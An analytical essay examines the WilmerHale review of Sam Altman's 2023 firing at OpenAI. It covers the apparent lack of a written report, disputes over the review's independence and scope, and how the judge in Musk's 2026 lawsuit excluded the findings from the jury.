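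Altman would not concede that the board had fired him for lying, and attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). That is almost the wording of the March 2024 summary, which Altman could easily adopt because the Special Committee had blamed neither side. But the summary also includes the finding that the directors had announced their true reasons, and the reason they gave was his lack of candour. Altman can consistently maintain that the directors were wrong about him, but it is harder for him to maintain that they fired him over a mere miscommunication.

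## Was there a full report, and how independent was the review?

When OpenAI announced the end of the WilmerHale review in March 2024, it mentioned only "findings", which the Special Committee had reviewed and summarised. It did not say that the law firm had written a report. Many people assumed that there was one and that OpenAI was keeping it private, since a summary normally condenses something longer. Commentators were soon referring to "the WilmerHale report", and Gerut wrote of "the published review", although OpenAI had published only the summary. The obvious complaint in 2024 was that OpenAI should release the rest.

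Two years later it emerged that there was probably no report to release. On 6 April 2026 The New Yorker published a long article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz on Altman's trustworthiness. Semafor and other outlets covered it the same day. *Sam Altman May Control* (2026), a post on the legal trade blog eDiscovery Today, relayed the article's main news about the review, that it had "produced no written report, only oral briefings".

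Farrow repeated this later that month in an interview with The Verge, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. He said that he and Marantz had confirmed it, and that the public got only a press release of about 800 words. He also said that many legal experts he spoke to found this extraordinary, and that many people at OpenAI found it shocking.

Farrow did not say in the interview who had confirmed it, but Altman's response supports him. When the reporters asked who had received the findings, Altman talked about who had been at the briefings and did not mention a document. Musk's lawyers later listed the review-related exhibits they wanted to keep from the jury, and the list did not include a report. This is weaker evidence because OpenAI could have withheld a confidential report from Musk.

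WilmerHale seems never to have written a document that set out the evidence, dealt with the conflicts between witnesses and committed the firm to conclusions. Its lawyers must still have put a good deal in writing, since a firm takes notes during an inquiry of that size and probably prepares outlines before it briefs a client.

### Why lawyers might avoid writing a report

Attorney-client privilege lets a client, including a company, keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court and public view if their purpose was to get legal advice. In Upjohn v. United States (1981), the Supreme Court applied the privilege to what employees tell a company's lawyers during an internal investigation, but held that it does not cover the underlying facts. Musk's lawyers could, for example, ask Toner under oath what Altman told the directors in 2022, even though she later described it to WilmerHale.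 In July 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give Musk documents about the firing (Eslinger, 2025, *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*).

Attorney-client privilege covers written and spoken advice equally, so OpenAI did not need oral briefings to obtain it. But privilege can fail, and oral briefings leave less to disclose if it does. A client can lose it by showing the advice to outsiders, such as investors or auditors. A judge can also decide that the lawyers were really giving business advice, which is a serious risk when the question is who should run a company. The other side would then get the lawyers' full reasoning from a written report, but only notes and people's memories from oral briefings. OpenAI had reason to worry, because investors had been exploring legal action within days of the firing.

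Reporting orally is therefore a normal precaution, but a client that wanted to hide bad findings would also choose it. We can infer little from that choice about whether WilmerHale found something damaging.

### What a report would have added

A written report would have answered some of the questions that the March 2024 summary left open. WilmerHale concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and in a report the firm would normally have explained what conduct it meant and what standard it had applied. The committee would also have found it harder to describe the findings selectively, since anyone with a copy could have compared the summary with the report. Former directors who disagreed could have said where they thought the lawyers went wrong.

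Farrow compared the review with the inquiries into Enron and WorldCom, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals in 2001 and 2002. In each case a special committee of the board investigated and published a report of hundreds of pages. The law firm that advised both committees, Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering, became part of WilmerHale in a 2004 merger, so WilmerHale had experience with such reports.

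The Enron inquiry is a particularly useful comparison because its committee was not obviously independent either. William Powers, its chairman, had joined Enron's board to lead the investigation, and one of the other two members had been a director during the misconduct. Readers who distrusted the committee could at least check its reasoning against the transactions it described, while people who distrust Taylor and Summers have almost nothing to check in OpenAI's case.

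But Enron and WorldCom were public companies that had misstated their accounts by enormous sums. By the time the reports came out, both were bankrupt and regulators and prosecutors were already investigating. OpenAI was a private organisation whose directors had fallen out with its chief executive, and nobody was forcing it to publish anything. The two earlier cases show that a board can publish a full account of its lawyers' investigation, but not that boards usually do. Farrow seems to accept that the law does not require publication, since one of the reforms he mentioned in the interview was a stricter duty to keep written public records of internal investigations.

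### The complaints about independence

Critics objected that Altman had helped choose the people who oversaw the review. eDiscovery Today said he had coordinated with Nadella to select Taylor and Summers, and Farrow called them "the two board members Sam helped install to oversee it".

Altman's text messages to Microsoft's executives, described in GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*, support this up to a point. After he proposed the two men, Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night, and Altman gave him the number. But Altman also wrote of the arrangement that "it's bullshit but i want to save this", which does not sound like he was choosing people who would judge him favorably. Nadella testified that the old board, which had to agree to the new directors, could have ignored his suggestions. Taylor was also one of the two people the staff had asked for in their open letter.

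Altman did not appoint his own investigators, but Taylor and Summers did owe their seats to the deal that brought him back. A finding that he had to go would have reopened the crisis they had been recruited to end. They could have been honest and still preferred a finding that let everyone move on.

Critics also said WilmerHale had investigated the wrong question. In *OpenAI #16*, a commentary on the New Yorker article, the blogger thezvi read the article as showing that Taylor and Summers had looked only for specific criminal conduct rather than examining Altman's past behaviour more generally. He called the investigation "mostly fake". This is a hostile reading, but eDiscovery Today also reported that employees had criticised the review's focus.

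The summary gives this complaint some support. The committee said that OpenAI's finances and its statements to investors and customers had not motivated the firing. A company can face fraud claims over both. The prior board had objected to a long series of small deceptions that might each have been legal, so a lawyer looking for crimes could examine all of them and find nothing. But the committee said that WilmerHale had also evaluated management and governance issues, and the finding about a "loss of trust" is not about crime. The firm probably looked at more than thezvi allows, though the committee published so little that it is hard to tell how much more.

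*Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an anonymous online summary of the New Yorker article, reports that investigators contacted key figures late and that six people close to the inquiry thought it was designed to limit transparency. Six is a substantial number if they knew the inquiry well, but this is a second-hand account of unnamed people. An investigator may also have good reasons to see an important witness late, such as wanting to read the documents first.

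### The case for the review

Taylor and Summers gave their fullest defence of the review in their reply to Toner and McCauley in The Economist. They called WilmerHale a prestigious firm and stressed how much work it had done, as The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members* reported. They also wrote that the firm had interviewed Toner and McCauley, so the complaint about missing witnesses cannot apply to two of Altman's most important critics.

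This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the review was a sham. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about scope, because a firm can do a lot of work on a narrow question. Taylor and Summers could not have answered the complaint about oral briefings, because nobody had made it yet.

WilmerHale had reason to be careful. Bloomberg Law noted in December 2023 that the firm was trying to recover from the embarrassment of helping prepare two university presidents for a disastrous congressional hearing. A whitewash that later came to light would have further damaged its reputation. But the firm worked for the committee and could not publish its findings without its client's permission.

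The committee could also argue that it did not need a formal report. It had to decide whether Altman should stay, and two people can decide that after hearing from and questioning their lawyers. James Park, a professor of corporate law at UCLA, told Bloomberg Law at the time that the investigation would help the new board make credible decisions. But Simon Gaugush, a former federal prosecutor, told the same reporter that such investigations can also rebuild the faith of employees and investors. Oral briefings are adequate for helping a board decide, but much worse for rebuilding faith, because employees and investors didn't hear them.

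### Who heard the findings?

Even some directors who joined later may not have received the oral briefings. In the passage thezvi quotes, Farrow and Marantz asked Altman whether anyone besides Taylor and Summers had received them, and he said he believed that all the directors who joined after his reinstatement had. A person with direct knowledge of the situation told the reporters that this was "an absolute, outright lie."

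Farrow said in the interview that Altman's statement did appear to be untrue, but that Altman might have been misinformed. That is possible, because Altman was the subject of the review and was not on the board while it was going on, so he may not have known at first hand who attended the briefings. Altman also said only that he "believed" his statement was true. But he has been on the board with these directors since March 2024 and could have asked them. The accusation comes from one unnamed person, and a list of who attended each briefing would confirm or refute it.

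Taylor and Summers, who advised the board to endorse Altman's return, were two of its three members. The directors who arrived later had to supervise Altman without having taken part in the review or the decision. If nobody briefed them, they knew little more about WilmerHale's findings than the public did.

Summers, one of the two people who could tell them, resigned from the board in November 2025 after revelations about his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, GeekWire reported. That left Taylor as the only committee member still on the board. Taylor or WilmerHale could still brief the other directors, but a briefing given years later from notes is a poor substitute for a report written at the time. Some board members told Farrow and Marantz that the continuing questions could create what one member called "a need for another investigation".

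Farrow thought the missing documentation could also cause legal trouble. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law allows shareholders with a proper purpose to demand to inspect a company's records, and he suggested they might do so if OpenAI sold shares to the public. They might not get much, because since a 2025 amendment the section has mostly covered formal records, such as minutes and materials given to directors, and oral briefings produce few of those. Access could also be limited because the committee belonged to the nonprofit's board, while the shareholders would own part of the business the nonprofit controls.

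### What the jury was allowed to hear

The review's independence nearly became an issue at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. On 24 February 2026, two months before the trial, Musk's lawyers asked the court to keep WilmerHale's findings from the jury. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that they relied on a rule that lets judges exclude evidence that could unfairly sway or confuse jurors. They were presumably worried that jurors might take the review as proof that independent experts had cleared Altman.

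The lawyers also argued that the findings were hearsay, meaning statements made outside court that a party wants to use to prove what they assert, and that OpenAI had disclosed privileged material selectively. Courts generally do not let a party rely on the favourable parts of its lawyers' advice while using privilege to withhold the rest, because the other side then cannot test what was disclosed.

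Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted Musk's request in part on 25 March, in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). Witnesses could say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the firing, but defence witnesses could not say that "a prominent law firm conducted an independent investigation upon which OpenAI relied". She also saw no basis for admitting the five exhibits at issue: board resolutions, OpenAI's press release about the results, two sets of emails about media coverage and a social media post by Murati.

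Her reason was practical. Jurors could hear that OpenAI had relied on its lawyers, because it was "neither surprising nor controversial" that an organisation would do so. But if OpenAI used the scope or nature of the investigation to strengthen its position, Musk would be entitled to attack it, and the court would need "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". Jurors would then have had to hear who chose WilmerHale, whom it interviewed and what it left out, in a case about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

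The judge did not rule on the quality or independence of the review, or on whether OpenAI had misused privilege. Her ruling was not a rebuke of the review, though it could sound like one in *Ketamine, WilmerHale Probe Off Limits In Musk-OpenAI Trial* (Atkins, 2026), which grouped the review with Musk's alleged drug use as subjects she had excluded. She treated other outside inquiries in much the same way. OpenAI witnesses could say that they had negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware over the company's restructuring, but could not tell the jury what those officials had decided. She wanted to avoid a mini-trial there too, and nobody from either office was going to testify.

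A written report might not have changed the outcome. It would still have been an out-of-court statement, and OpenAI would have had to give up privilege to use it.

The ruling left the jury with a lopsided picture of the firing. In the same order, the judge allowed deposition testimony about the Economist article in which Toner and McCauley had criticised Altman. Jurors could hear the former directors' accusations, but not that a law firm had examined the matter and concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The distinction was legally sensible, because Toner and McCauley had answered lawyers' questions under oath about what they wrote, and WilmerHale had not. The judge also excluded a Wall Street Journal article about the firing that Musk's side wanted to use, because its author was not a witness.

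### Why the verdict did not settle it

The trial ended on 18 May 2026. Dechert (2026), the law firm that defended Microsoft, reported that the nine jurors unanimously found OpenAI, Altman and Brockman not liable and concluded that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations. The verdict was advisory, so the judge could have departed from it, but she followed it and dismissed all the claims, including one that Microsoft had aided the alleged wrongdoing.

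A claim that comes too late fails whether or not it is true, so "not liable" doesn't necessarily mean the defendants did nothing wrong. To decide whether Musk had missed the deadline, jurors had to work out when he knew, or should have known, that OpenAI was turning into a commercial business. Microsoft's lawyers used his own tweets to show that he had known for too long. Jurors could reach that conclusion without forming a view on whether Altman had been candid with the prior board.

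A verdict on the merits would probably not have answered that question either. Musk's claims were about OpenAI's charitable purpose and the money others had allegedly made by abandoning it. Nobody was suing over the firing, which came up as evidence about Altman's honesty and the board's ability to supervise him.
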